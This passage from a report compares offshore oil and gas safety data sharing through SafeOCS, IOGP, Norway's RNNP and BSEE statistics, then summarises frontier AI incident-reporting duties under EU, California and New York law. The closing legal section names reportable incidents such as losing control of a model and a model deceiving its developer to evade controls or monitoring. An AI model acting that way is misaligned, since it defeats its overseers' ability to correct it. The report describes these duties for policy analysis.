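The same gap limits what can be learned from the pilot about particular jobs. Crews may drop objects most often during lifting because lifting is dangerous, or because they do so much of it. Knowing the number of lifts would help to tell which, but hours worked would be easier to collect. Operators already report their hours to the regulator every year, and COS uses hours to calculate its members' rates. BTS could ask each participant for the same figures, as long as it didn't count a contractor's hours twice when both the contractor and the operator reported them.

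Rates would still be misleading if companies reported different shares of their near misses, as they are for equipment failures.

### What companies get for taking part

Companies benefit mainly by comparing their own records with the industry's. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Program* (Collia and Moreau, 2020) describes plans for an online dashboard where they could make this comparison themselves. A company might find that 40 percent of its falls were from a height, compared with 25 percent in the pilot, and decide to inspect its ladders and grating. It would need to be careful, because it would get the same result if its workers did not bother to report slips.

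Participants can also influence the programme. After the pilot, BTS set up a steering committee that included experts from companies that were sending data. According to SafeOCS, it now forms temporary working groups when it needs advice on a definition or a possible safety problem.

The public gets the pilot report, occasional presentations and the dashboard with its old data. Companies that stay out can read these too, so they get most of the published lessons without doing any of the work. The private comparison therefore has to be valuable enough to make joining worthwhile.

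Besides legal protection, companies got a programme they had helped to shape. At public meetings in 2014, they told BSEE that they would rather check the details and submit reports themselves than leave reporting to individual workers. SafeOCS later adopted this approach.

BSEE then campaigned for members. Angelle urged industry leaders to take part, and in 2018 BSEE and BTS held recruitment sessions in Texas and Louisiana, some at the offices of Fieldwood Energy and Baker Hughes. BSEE credits this outreach for the rise in participation. It may well be right, although pressure from a regulator fits poorly with a programme that promises to keep the regulator out. A company could please BSEE by signing an agreement, but most of the work comes later, when it prepares the data. This might explain why the number of signatures grew much faster than the published results, but no participant says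 so in BTS's or BSEE's public accounts.

There is less evidence about why other companies stayed out. The effort required is one likely reason. Some pilot companies struggled to assemble their data because they kept it in several systems that did not work together, and a small operator has fewer people to do that work. COS members already send accident figures to COS and may see little benefit in doing similar work twice. A contractor may also expect its customers to report the same events.

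BTS now needs more participants before it can safely publish new totals, but without new totals it has less to offer the companies it wants to recruit. It cannot easily solve this problem by itself. In 2024 it was still using conferences to encourage more companies to join.

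## What has worldwide voluntary sharing through IOGP produced?

The voluntary part of SafeOCS has not updated its public totals since April 2023, but an older voluntary scheme still publishes totals every year. The International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), whose members produced about 40 percent of the world's oil and gas in 2019, has collected their accident figures since 1985. It has also collected descriptions of their fatal accidents since 1991, according to its *Learning from events*.

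IOGP does not require its members to report, but 58 of its 71 operating companies did for 2023, covering work in 92 countries, according to IOGP (2026), a draft of its latest safety statistics. An operator normally includes its contractors' hours and injuries with its own. Only 28 percent of the hours reported for 2024 were offshore.

### Deaths per 100 million hours

The fatal accident rate is the number of employees and contractors who die at work for every 100 million hours worked, which is about a year's work for 50,000 full-time employees. JPT (2025) reports that members had 32 deaths in 4,159 million hours in 2024:

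32 ÷ 4,159 × 100 = 0.77

That was more than 90 percent below the 1985 rate. In 2025, however, members had 52 deaths in 7 percent fewer hours, according to *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, a letter from IOGP's safety director (Frost, 2026). The hours for 2022 and 2025 in the table are estimates from the published rates and percentage changes.

| Year | Deaths | Hours worked (millions) | Fatal accident rate |
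|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33 | About 2,600 | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 27 | 3,291 | 0.82 |
| 2024 | 32 | 4,159 | 0.77 |
| 2025 | 52 | About 3,900 | 1.35 |

A single large accident can push the rate up, but the number of fatal accidents also rose, from 21 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. If the risk per hour had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference that large only about 1 percent of the time.

The increase in deaths in 2025 was all on land, where they rose from 17 to 39. Offshore deaths fell from 15 to 13, but the offshore death rate rose slightly, from 1.31 to 1.37, because hours worked offshore fell by a larger proportion. The overall injury rate fell from 0.81 to 0.75 per million hours, so it did not reflect the rise in deaths.

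### Four tiers of process safety events

IOGP sorts process safety events into four tiers, including the Tier 1 and Tier 2 categories that the Center for Offshore Safety also uses. The table illustrates each tier with the example of a corroding gas pipe.

| Tier | What it measures | Example | Does IOGP publish totals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Escapes of material with the most serious results, or above a high threshold | The pipe bursts and the fire badly injures a worker | Yes |
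| 2 | Smaller escapes | The pipe leaks enough gas to pass a lower threshold | Yes |
| 3 | Failed barriers without Tier 1 or 2 results | An inspector finds that the pipe wall is too thin | No |
| 4 | How well a company looks after its barriers | The company completes 80 percent of its pipe inspections on time | No |

Tier 1 events are too rare for most companies to learn much from their own. *Learning from Global Upstream Process Safety Event Data* (Walker, Fargie and colleagues, 2022) counted 96 fatal process safety events among IOGP members between 2000 and 2021, which killed 216 people. Among 50 companies, that would average about one per company every 11 years. IOGP began pooling process safety events in a 2010 pilot and added them to its annual data request in 2014.

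IOGP leaves out Tiers 3 and 4 because it designed them mainly for use within a company or at one site. A leak of a given size counts the same way anywhere in the world, but the number of failed barriers depends on how many barriers a site has and how often it tests them. A careful company could easily look worse than a careless one, as with the equipment failures reported to SafeOCS.

In June 2022, Olav Skår of IOGP told the National Academies that IOGP had decided to start sharing Tier 3 indicators among its members. Four years later, there is no public sign that it has. The process safety figures for 2025 in IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) still cover only Tiers 1 and 2. Members may be sharing Tier 3 figures in the restricted members' area of IOGP's website, but Frost (2026) wrote in *Monthly Reflections July 2026* that IOGP was still working on leading indicators with other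 organisations. In 2026, IOGP is also asking members for data on incidents that could have killed or permanently impaired someone, which should bring more near misses into its statistics.

The published rates can mislead when the number of hours worked changes. The Tier 1 rate fell from 0.12 events per million hours in 2022 to 0.08 in 2024, according to process safety data from IOGP (2026). But the number of events rose slightly, from 176 to 185, while hours rose by 48 percent and the number of companies went from 47 to 48. If the extra hours came from less dangerous work, or from companies that record fewer of their leaks, the rate would fall even if safety had not improved.

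### One safety alert

For many years IOGP also circulated safety alerts, short accounts of incidents that had caused or could have caused a death or major injury. These could give engineers details that statistics can't, such as which part to inspect. According to IOGP's *Safety Alerts*, oil companies, regulators and suppliers could all write one by filling in a form and emailing it to IOGP. IOGP posted the alerts online and emailed them to anyone who had registered.

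Alert 273, from May 2016, concerned a 28-inch-wide crude oil pipeline under about 100 times atmospheric pressure. Two technicians in a pit were removing a corrosion coupon, a piece of metal that engineers leave inside a pipe to see how fast it corrodes. The plug holding the coupon shot out at high speed, according to the text in *Monday Accident & Lessons Learned* (Paradies, 2016). Oil spilled, but nobody was hurt. In July the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) passed the alert on to its readers in *Stored pressure* (2016), without naming a company.

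IOGP published a follow-up in September, which the contractors' association IMCA relayed in *Failure of threads* (2016). The screw threads on the fitting had worn down too far to hold the plug. The fitting dated from 1987, and technicians had removed and replaced the plug an estimated 140 times or more. Another company could use these details to decide which of its own fittings to check, without knowing whose pipeline it was.

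IOGP has since stopped circulating alerts, and its *Safety Zone* directs companies to Toolbox, a free website where the Energy Institute, a professional body, collects lessons from incidents.

IOGP has continued to share lessons about well control separately. After Macondo, it set up a database where members report well control incidents and near misses. In February 2021 it emailed subscribers about a crew that had unlocked test equipment from a well without proving that there was no pressure beneath it. The equipment shot out, and the crew closed the blowout preventer. *IOGP Well Control Incident Lesson Sharing*, from the training body IWCF, matched the incident to the parts of IWCF's syllabus on managing risk and testing blowout preventers. This gave instructors a real example to teach from, which may be more useful than sending busy rig crews another email.

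The well control database is small, though. By the end of 2019, members had sent it 172 usable reports from around the world, according to IOGP's *Review of Well Control Incidents* (2021). The nine companies in the SafeOCS pilot recorded about 80 well control events in four years in the Gulf of Mexico alone. IOGP's reviewers found human factors in 71 percent of the 172 incidents and failed barriers in 67 percent, and many incidents involved both. Parkinson (2023) pointed out in *IOGP Report 637* that the reports came from a limited number of companies and that IOGP does not record how many wells its members drill. IOGP therefore can't calculate how often these incidents happen.

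### Rules written from fatal accidents

IOGP has also turned its data into two short sets of rules for front-line workers. HSE Review (2025) quotes Steve Norton, then IOGP's safety director, as saying that both came from an analysis of fatal accidents. The nine Life-Saving Rules, published in 2018, cover dangers such as working at height and standing in the path of a moving load. For the second set, the Process Safety Fundamentals, IOGP studied 56 fatal events and 139 that could have been much worse, all from 2007 to 2017, to find the situations most likely to kill people. IOGP's accounts of this work do not mention the safety alerts, so the alerts may have contributed little.

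There is little evidence that the Life-Saving Rules have reduced deaths. Frost writes that 75 to 93 percent of fatal incidents each year since 2018 involved a breach of at least one rule. This suggests that the rules cover the right dangers, as expected, since IOGP wrote them from similar accidents. If many more workers were following them, the fatal accident rate should have fallen. Instead it rose from 1.01 in 2018 to 1.35 in 2025, despite a drop to 0.82 in 2019, the year covered by JPT's *IOGP Reports Fewer Fatalities and Injuries in 2019*. Nearly all of the rate's long decline since 1985 came before the 2018 rules.

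The rules may still have prevented some deaths, because the companies and countries in the data also changed, which could have hidden the effect. A better test would compare each company's fatal accidents before and after it adopted the rules.

### Why companies still take part

IOGP's reports list the companies that sent data but show each company's results under a code. A company can therefore compare its accident rate with everyone else's without revealing its own. Members can also see who did not take part, which probably puts some pressure on them to report.

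The scheme's size also helps, because a total for about 50 companies reveals little about any one of them. SafeOCS's smaller programme lacks this protection. Companies also risk relatively little by sharing, since national authorities usually know about deaths and serious injuries already and IOGP cannot fine anyone. The well control database collects more sensitive information, and far fewer companies seem to contribute to it.

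But voluntary reporting leaves gaps. In 2024, three fatal Tier 1 events were missing from IOGP's main process safety totals because the companies involved reported the deaths but did not take part in the process safety survey. IOGP's data also exclude non-member companies, which produce more than half of the world's oil and gas. If companies with weak safety management are less likely to join or report, IOGP's rates will make the industry look safer than it is.

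IOGP staff and experts from member companies review each submission, with the submitting company's name hidden from the experts. Staff can exclude figures that a company cannot confirm. These checks can catch a misclassified leak, but not an accident that a company left out, because nobody from IOGP visits sites to look for missing records.

The regional figures for 2024 suggest that some injuries go unrecorded. According to HSE Review, North America's rate for all recordable injuries was twice the world average, but its rate for injuries serious enough to keep someone off work was only about 17 percent higher. The more likely explanation is that companies elsewhere record fewer of their minor injuries, though North American workers may have more of them.

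### Norway measures the whole industry

Norway's offshore regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), avoids many of these gaps by running its own annual study of risk in the industry. The study, known as RNNP, dates from 1999 and covers every production platform and mobile rig on the Norwegian shelf, as well as passenger helicopters. Havtil combines its own incident records with data from the companies. Representatives of employers and workers comment on the method and results.

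The study focuses on events that could have led to a major accident. Havtil (2025) counted 32 of these in 2024, excluding helicopter incidents, a similar number to other recent years. They included 14 well control incidents, five sizeable leaks of oil or gas, and nine cases of damage to structures or maritime systems.

Because some near misses are much more dangerous than others, Havtil also gives each one a weight based on how many people it could have killed, and adds up the weights. If a small leak had a weight of 1 and a large leak 20, a year with ten small leaks would score 10, while a year with three small leaks and one large one would score 23, despite having fewer leaks. Havtil's total has fallen over the long term but was higher in 2024 than in 2023. One serious event can change the total sharply, so Havtil pays more attention to the trend than to any single year.

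Havtil also publishes the kind of leading indicators that IOGP leaves to individual companies. It collects test results for safety barriers from across the industry and has found large differences between platforms. It also tracks overdue maintenance. At the end of 2024, companies had about 8.5 percent more identified but unfinished repair work than a year earlier. A study of data from 2015 to 2023 found more incidents at sites with more unfinished repairs. This gives the regulator a good reason to ask about the backlog, though it doesn't prove that the delays caused the incidents, since older sites may have more of both.

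Surveys let workers describe problems that their employers might not report. Of the 106 divers and other diving staff who answered a 2024 survey, 28.6 percent agreed at least partly that they felt uncomfortable pointing out breaches of safety rules. SafeOCS lost a similar source of information when it stopped inviting reports from individual workers.

Norway's approach would be harder to copy where companies, unions and the regulator trust each other less. Sharing is also easier in Norway than through IOGP because it involves one country and one regulator. But Norway's example shows that an industry can pool information about weak barriers before an accident, and that a regulator can collect it without promising that reports will be anonymous.

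Measuring risk has not ensured that lessons spread, even in Norway. According to Parkinson's summary, the Norwegian regulator reported in November 2023 that companies still needed to get better at learning from incidents and sharing what they learned.

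## Has offshore work become safer, and can data sharing take the credit?

Workers on the US Outer Continental Shelf now suffer fewer injuries per hour worked than in 2010. Deaths have not clearly fallen since the year after Macondo, reported fires have increased, and losses of well control have fluctuated. These figures come mostly from reports that the law requires, so they cover companies that never joined a voluntary scheme. They have gaps, and some contradict each other.

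### What the regulator publishes

Besides reporting individual incidents, operators must file form BSEE-0131 each year, listing their injuries, hours worked and smallest oil spills. Fifty-two companies filed the form for 2024, according to BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025). The 43 of them that produced oil or gas accounted for 99.3 percent of OCS production.

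The regulator also investigates selected incidents. BSEE's *Accident Investigations* describes two kinds of formal investigation. Local district office staff carry out district investigations, and a regional director appoints a panel for the most serious cases, such as deaths and large spills.

| Public record | Does it name the company? |
|---|---|
| Annual incident statistics | Not in the totals, but the raw data list the operator |
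| Form BSEE-0131 | No, the regulator publishes only industry totals |
| District investigation reports | Yes |
| Panel investigation reports | Yes |
| Running list of investigations | No, only the lease and its location |
| Safety profiles of operators and facilities | Not public |

District reports can describe near misses in detail. On 1 December 2025 a sudden storm hit the Helix Producer 1, a production vessel that Talos operates in the Gulf. The vessel uses thrusters to stay above a buoy that carries the pipes from the wells. The wind rose from 20 to more than 77 miles per hour in about a minute and pushed the vessel out of position. The crew shut in the wells and started an emergency disconnection, but the buoy did not release. The wind soon dropped, and nobody was hurt.

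BSEE's *Accident Investigation Report* (2026), published six months later, names Talos and attributes the accident to a hydraulic piston that failed to open. Rust may have jammed the piston, although a contractor who later took it apart found no fault. The report also describes the tests Talos ran and its changes to maintenance. SafeOCS would have struggled to keep this account anonymous, because the Helix Producer 1 is the only production vessel in the Gulf that holds its position with thrusters.

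Bud's Offshore Energy counts 31 district investigations in 2024, a third fewer than the average for the previous four years. The drop doesn't necessarily mean there were fewer accidents, since officials choose which ones to investigate.

The regulator combines data from inspections, audits and incidents into profiles of operators and facilities, which it uses to decide where to inspect. These profiles are its most useful combination of data, but it keeps them internal. The National Academies found that outsiders can download many of the underlying datasets but can't always link them by company and facility. They thought publishing more of this data would help people understand how well the industry performs.

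### Late reports

District investigations are fairly quick. By early November 2026, officials had finished investigating 13 of the 20 most recent incidents in BOEM's *Listing and Status of Incident Investigations*, including one from August.

Panel investigations are much slower. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, four panel reports published in 2023 came out between 29 and 31 months after the incidents. One concerned a worker who died in May 2021 while testing the pressure in an old well for Fieldwood Energy. He had no written procedure, and nobody had fitted a pressure regulator or a safety valve to the hose. The gauge could display either psi or bars, and one bar is about 14.5 psi. The steel casing burst seconds after he read out a pressure of 175, apparently believing it was in psi. If the gauge was set to bars, the true pressure was about 2,540 psi.

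Any company with a similar gauge could have used that lesson immediately. The panel seems to have done most of its work within three months, but BSEE (2023) did not release the report until that November. In August 2026, the newest entry in BSEE's *Panel Investigation Reports* was still about a death in March 2022.

Slow investigations are an old problem. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BSEE had made limited progress improving its investigations and still relied on policies from before Macondo, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2016). Other agencies can be slow too. The final actions on a 2019 lifeboat accident at Shell's Auger platform date from October 2023, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Accidents Investigations*.

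### How many people died in 2022?

BSEE's incident figures for 2022, posted in March 2024, showed one death. Writing on Bud's Offshore Energy, Danenberger counted five. The difference is the four people killed in a helicopter crash on a platform's landing deck in December 2022.

BSEE usually explains that it leaves helicopter and lifeboat deaths out of some of its counts because other federal agencies investigate those accidents. Danenberger replies that BSEE's agreement with the Coast Guard gives it responsibility for landing decks, and that the public needs a single count whichever agency investigates. His second point is hard to dispute, because BSEE's own statistics page includes two helicopter deaths and two lifeboat deaths in its total for 2019 but in July 2026 still showed one death for 2022.

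Other official figures also conflict. A data table from BSEE (2025) lists five deaths for 2022, while the agency's charts from the same month show one. For 2024, the table lists three deaths under BSEE's jurisdiction, and the charts show one. The table also lists only two deaths under BSEE's jurisdiction for 2012, although a BSEE panel investigated an explosion on a Black Elk platform that killed three workers that November.

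The main counts exclude some deaths because BSEE classes them as non-occupational, for example when a worker dies of a chronic illness. The radio station WWNO examined 83 known deaths of offshore workers in the Gulf between 2005 and 2019. Bud's Offshore Energy reports that nearly half did not fit BSEE's reporting criteria and that BSEE had classed 24 as non-occupational.

Companies also break the reporting rules. DOI OIG's *Operator Modified Equipment Without BSEE Approval* describes an operator that did not report a discharge or gas leak. So compulsory reports are incomplete too, though they cover deaths much more fully than the Center for Offshore Safety's voluntary figures do.

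Danenberger recalls that the regulator used to update its incident tables within 30 days of the end of each quarter. In early 2026 he was still waiting for the 2024 figures. By July the statistics page had the figures for both 2024 and 2025.

### A smaller table in 2026

Until 2025 the regulator published one table that put deaths, fires and losses of well control next to hours worked, platforms, rigs and inspections. In 2026 the new Marine Minerals Administration reduced the table to the data from form BSEE-0131. According to the new table's notes, the old format left readers unsure which figures came from operators and which from the agency's own records, and the removed figures are still available elsewhere on the agency's website.

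Clearer labels could have fixed the confusion. Readers must now gather numbers from several places to find out whether fires are becoming more common per platform. The agency also corrected errors in the data for 2020 to 2024. Most of the corrections were small, such as an increase of about 1 percent in the hours for 2020.

### Injuries and deaths

The table below combines the old and new tables with the incident statistics. The injury rate counts injuries and illnesses that kept someone off work or off their normal duties, per 200,000 hours. COVID-19 cases distort the rate from 2020 to 2022, and the agency says it can't verify how many there were.

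| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Deaths | Injury rate | Fires | Fires per million hours | Losses of well control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (fiscal year) | Unknown | 3 or 4 | Unknown | 144 | Unknown | 3 |
| 2010 | 94.4 | 12 | 0.45 | 130 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2011 | 125.0 | 2 | 0.43 | 106 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2012 | 122.0 | 3 | 0.39 | 141 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 2013 | 115.8 | 2 | 0.33 | 109 | 0.9 | 7 |
| 2014 | 126.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 121 | 1.0 | 4 |
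| 2015 | 106.7 | 1 | 0.27 | 92 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2016 | 78.3 | 1 | 0.28 | 82 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 68.2 | 1 | 0.32 | 71 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2018 | 69.2 | 1 | 0.31 | 77 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 71.2 | 6 | 0.30 | 84 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 50.9 | 4 | COVID-19 | 87 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 2021 | 60.2 | 2 | COVID-19 | 118 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 71.2 | 5 | COVID-19 | 122 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 2023 | 72.4 | 0 | 0.32 | 152 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 2024 | 70.0 | 1 to 3 | 0.32 | 160 | 2.3 | 0 |
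| 2025 | 69.5 | 0 | 0.22 | 182 | 2.6 | 0 |

The deaths exclude non-occupational cases and three from COVID-19 in 2021.

Reliable rates begin only in 2010, the year of the Macondo disaster, because form BSEE-0131 was voluntary before then. These data therefore don't allow a comparison of rates before and after the disaster. The 2010 fire rates may also be slightly too high, because the companies that filed the form that year produced only about 84 percent of the oil and gas.

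The injury rate fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2015, then stayed close to 0.3 until 2024. The drop to 0.22 in 2025 may be the start of another improvement, but that is only one year of data.

Deaths are harder to interpret. In the three fiscal years before Macondo, 16 people died, or about five a year. From 2011 to 2025 the average was about two a year. Much of that difference could reflect a smaller workforce, and the later years look worse than the earlier ones once hours are taken into account:

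| Period | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 to 2018 | 12 | 1.5 |
| 2019 to 2025 | 18 to 20 | 3.9 to 4.3 |

Helicopter and lifeboat accidents caused eight of the later deaths. BSEE's charts place 11 deaths in the first period and nine in the second under the agency's own authority. The rate for these deaths still rises, from 1.4 to 1.9, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

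The two years without a death are still worth noting. According to Bud's Offshore Energy, 2023 was the first since at least 1963.

### Are there more fires, or more reports of fires?

Fires per million hours have more than doubled since 2017. The 152 fires in 2023 were the most since the data set began in 1996, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, and there have been more each year since. The rate of fires relative to the number of platforms and active rigs almost tripled between 2010 and 2024.

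BSEE attributes part of the rise to a notice it issued in 2019, which clarified that soot, charring, melting or a smell could be evidence of a reportable fire. An operator that once ignored a scorched cable might now report it.

The severity figures support this explanation for the most recent years. BSEE sorts fires into four levels, from signs of burning without a flame (level 1) to large or potentially uncontrollable fires (level 4).

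| Severity | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 45% | 51% | 64% |
| Level 2 | 32% | 41% | 27% |
| Level 3 | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| Level 4 | 9% | 3% | 2% |

Multiplying these shares by the yearly totals shows that level 3 and 4 fires fell from about 28 in 2022 to about 14 in 2024. Level 1 fires, the mildest category, rose from about 55 to about 102 and accounted for all of the increase in fires.

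The notice explains the earlier rise less well. The share of fires that BSEE recorded as having no obvious flame or electrical flash fell from 43 percent in 2019 to 14 percent in 2022. That share should have risen if the notice had mainly added reports of scorch marks and smells. On these figures, fires with a visible flame or flash roughly doubled, from about 48 to about 105.

One set of BSEE figures puts 14 percent of the 2022 fires in the no-flame group, and the other puts 45 percent there. The agency must have used different definitions or revised its classifications. BSEE was concerned enough to set up a team to review the fires, and in 2024 it reported that the team was still studying the trend.

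### Forty-four losses of well control

Losses of well control are the closest measure of the danger that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, and there were only 44 from 2010 to 2025. There were none in 2017 and four in 2021. BSEE divides the number of these events by the hours people spent on drilling and other well work.

| Period | Losses of well control | Drilling and well work hours (millions) | Events per million hours |
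|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2016 | 26 | 332 | 0.08 |
| 2017 to 2020 | 4 | 99 | 0.04 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 14 | 64 | 0.22 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 0 | 44 | 0 |

A single year means very little. If the risk per hour had been the same throughout, the 27 million hours in 2017 would have produced about two events:

44 ÷ 540 × 27 ≈ 2.2

A year with no events would then occur by chance about 11 percent of the time, and four or more events in 2021 would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Neither year alone is good evidence that safety had changed.

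Three bad years in a row are harder to attribute to chance. There were 14 events from 2021 to 2023, compared with about five expected at the average rate, and chance would produce 14 or more only about 0.1 percent of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because it singles out the worst three years after the fact. Even so, either the work became riskier for a while or people changed what they counted. Of the 14 events, five were underground, where fluid escapes from one layer of rock into another, six reached the surface, and three involved failed surface equipment or procedures.

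The choice of denominator matters too. The National Academies note that the 2021 rate was almost twice the previous high, in 2013. But each well job took far fewer hours in 2021 than in 2013. If the events are divided by the number of wells started plus the number of blocks with other well work, as BSEE does when it calculates hours per job, the order reverses:

2013: 7 ÷ (341 + 299) × 100 = 1.1 events per 100 jobs

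2021: 4 ÷ (117 + 425) × 100 = 0.7 events per 100 jobs

An operator choosing between the two measures could thus describe 2021 as the worst year on record or as better than 2013.

Low injury rates were not a reliable sign of good well control. In 2022, injury rates in drilling and well work were near or below their historic lows, while the rate of losses of well control stayed near its high, according to BSEE (2023). Well control figures can also leave out other disasters. There were no losses of well control in 2017, but BSEE reported that a broken pipe on the seabed released an estimated 16,000 barrels of oil from an LLOG development that October. It was the largest spill since Macondo.

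### What else changed after 2010

Data-sharing programmes were a small part of what changed offshore after Macondo. The government made safety management systems compulsory, introduced stricter rules for blowout preventers in 2016, and began to target inspections by risk in 2018. The industry also shrank.

| | 2010 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production platforms | 3,389 | 1,413 | −58% |
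| Active rigs | 124 | 49 | −60% |
| Wells started | 258 | 123 | −52% |
| Companies filing form BSEE-0131 | 91 | 52 | −43% |
| Inspectors | 77 | 126 | +64% |
| Production inspection visits per platform | 1.2 | 1.9 | +58% |
| Oil produced (million barrels) | 590 | 658 | +12% |

Fewer platforms and wells mean fewer places for an accident to happen. More frequent inspections could prevent accidents, or uncover incidents that operators would otherwise not have reported. But the average age of the Gulf's platforms rose from 24 years in 2010 to almost 37 in 2022, and older equipment is more likely to corrode or leak.

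The departure of one bad operator can improve the figures for everyone. Cox and its affiliates ran 435 Gulf platforms in June 2023 but had largely stopped operating by late 2024. Bud's Offshore Energy compares the violations that inspectors found in each half of that year:

| | First half of 2024 | Second half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and affiliates | 531 | 3 |
| All other operators | 500 | 430 |
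| Total | 1,031 | 433 |

Total violations fell by 58 percent, mostly because one company collapsed. Violations by the other operators fell by only 14 percent. Someone who saw only the totals might credit a new safety programme for the improvement.

The next few years may be just as hard to interpret. The Department of the Interior's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) requests $186 million for the budget activity that funds inspections, investigations and other work, down from $235 million in 2026. Oil production reached a record 714 million barrels in 2025, according to BSEE (2026).

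### Can sharing take the credit?

The timing does not suggest that SafeOCS made offshore work safer. Most of the fall in the injury rate came before the programme opened in May 2015. The Center for Offshore Safety began collecting figures in 2013, so it could have contributed to the later part of that fall, but the rate was already dropping before then. The three worst years for well control came after operators responsible for about 85 percent of production had joined the voluntary part of SafeOCS.

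This makes a large, quick effect from data sharing unlikely, but it doesn't show that sharing failed. Accidents might have been more frequent without it, and companies need time to collect records, find a pattern and change their equipment.

A better test would compare the change in each operator's accident rate after it joined the voluntary programme with the change at operators that joined later or never did. Comparing changes, not just rates, would matter because the companies that join may already be safer. Researchers would need each company's joining date, hours worked and type of work. BTS and the regulator hold much of this information, but hours are public only as industry totals.

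Losses of well control are too rare for even a good study to rely on. At the average rate since 2010 and today's level of activity, the industry would have fewer than two a year. If sharing halved the risk, researchers would need about 27 years of data from before sharing began and another 27 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual standard of evidence.

Researchers would do better to track one common fault. If BTS warned operators about a defective seal, researchers could compare how quickly the seal disappeared from rigs whose crews had acted on the warning and from similar rigs whose crews had not. The closest existing evidence is the fall in nickel-related valve failures after 2020, but without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell how much the shared reports contributed.

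The National Academies' 2023 review of the indicators makes neither kind of comparison, nor do BSEE's annual charts. The case for sharing therefore rests on particular faults that companies found and fixed, rather than on a measured fall in accidents.

### The National Academies' verdict

The Academies concluded that reporting to SafeOCS demonstrated "considerable progress" in developing safety indicators. But they found the trends in BSEE's data on process safety incidents inconclusive, partly because such events are rare and the numbers volatile. They judged the data too immature to estimate the industry's systemic risk, meaning the risk that weaknesses across many companies will lead to a major accident. They wrote that, for now, anyone assessing that risk must depend on expert judgement and qualitative evidence.

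Later figures give little reason to change this verdict. Two years without a loss of well control are encouraging, but they followed three unusually bad years. The number of fires is still rising, and BSEE has not fully explained why.

GAO's later review, *Offshore Oil and Gas*, examined a different problem, which is that companies have failed to remove old wells and platforms on time. GAO warned that storms and corrosion can topple neglected platforms and cause spills, and that delay makes removal more dangerous. The regulator already knows which structures are overdue, so reducing this risk depends on enforcing the deadlines.

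## What must frontier AI companies report about incidents today?

The European Union and California require the companies that develop the most capable AI models to report some serious incidents, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. An offshore operator must report even a small platform fire that hurts nobody, but AI companies have no comparable duty for minor incidents. They disclose other incidents voluntarily, sometimes months later.

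### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes the widest reporting duty, covering providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most powerful ones. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities.

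An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticized.

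A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds detail to the Act's requirements, and the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused. The code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets four reporting deadlines, each counted from when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident.

| Deadline | What the model led to |
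|---|---|
| 2 days | A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| 10 days | A death |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations |

The five-day category matters because the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity. A company that signs the code therefore agrees to report a serious cyberattack by its model without having to decide whether the damage was "serious harm to property".

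The first report describes what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and how the company is responding. A company must file one even if it only reasonably suspects that the model played a part. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025).

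Under the code, companies have to report near misses only as supporting evidence. If a model causes a serious incident and the company has noticed a connected pattern of near misses, the company should include that pattern in its report. If no serious incident happens, the company doesn't have to report the near misses.

The Commission must protect trade secrets in the reports it receives, and it says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the AI Office also enforces the rules, and nothing prevents it from investigating an event it learned about from a company's own report. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

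### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies many of SB 53's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. The wording is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, and in the bill text from the New York State Senate:

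1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

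The threshold for a catastrophic risk is very high. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades human control.

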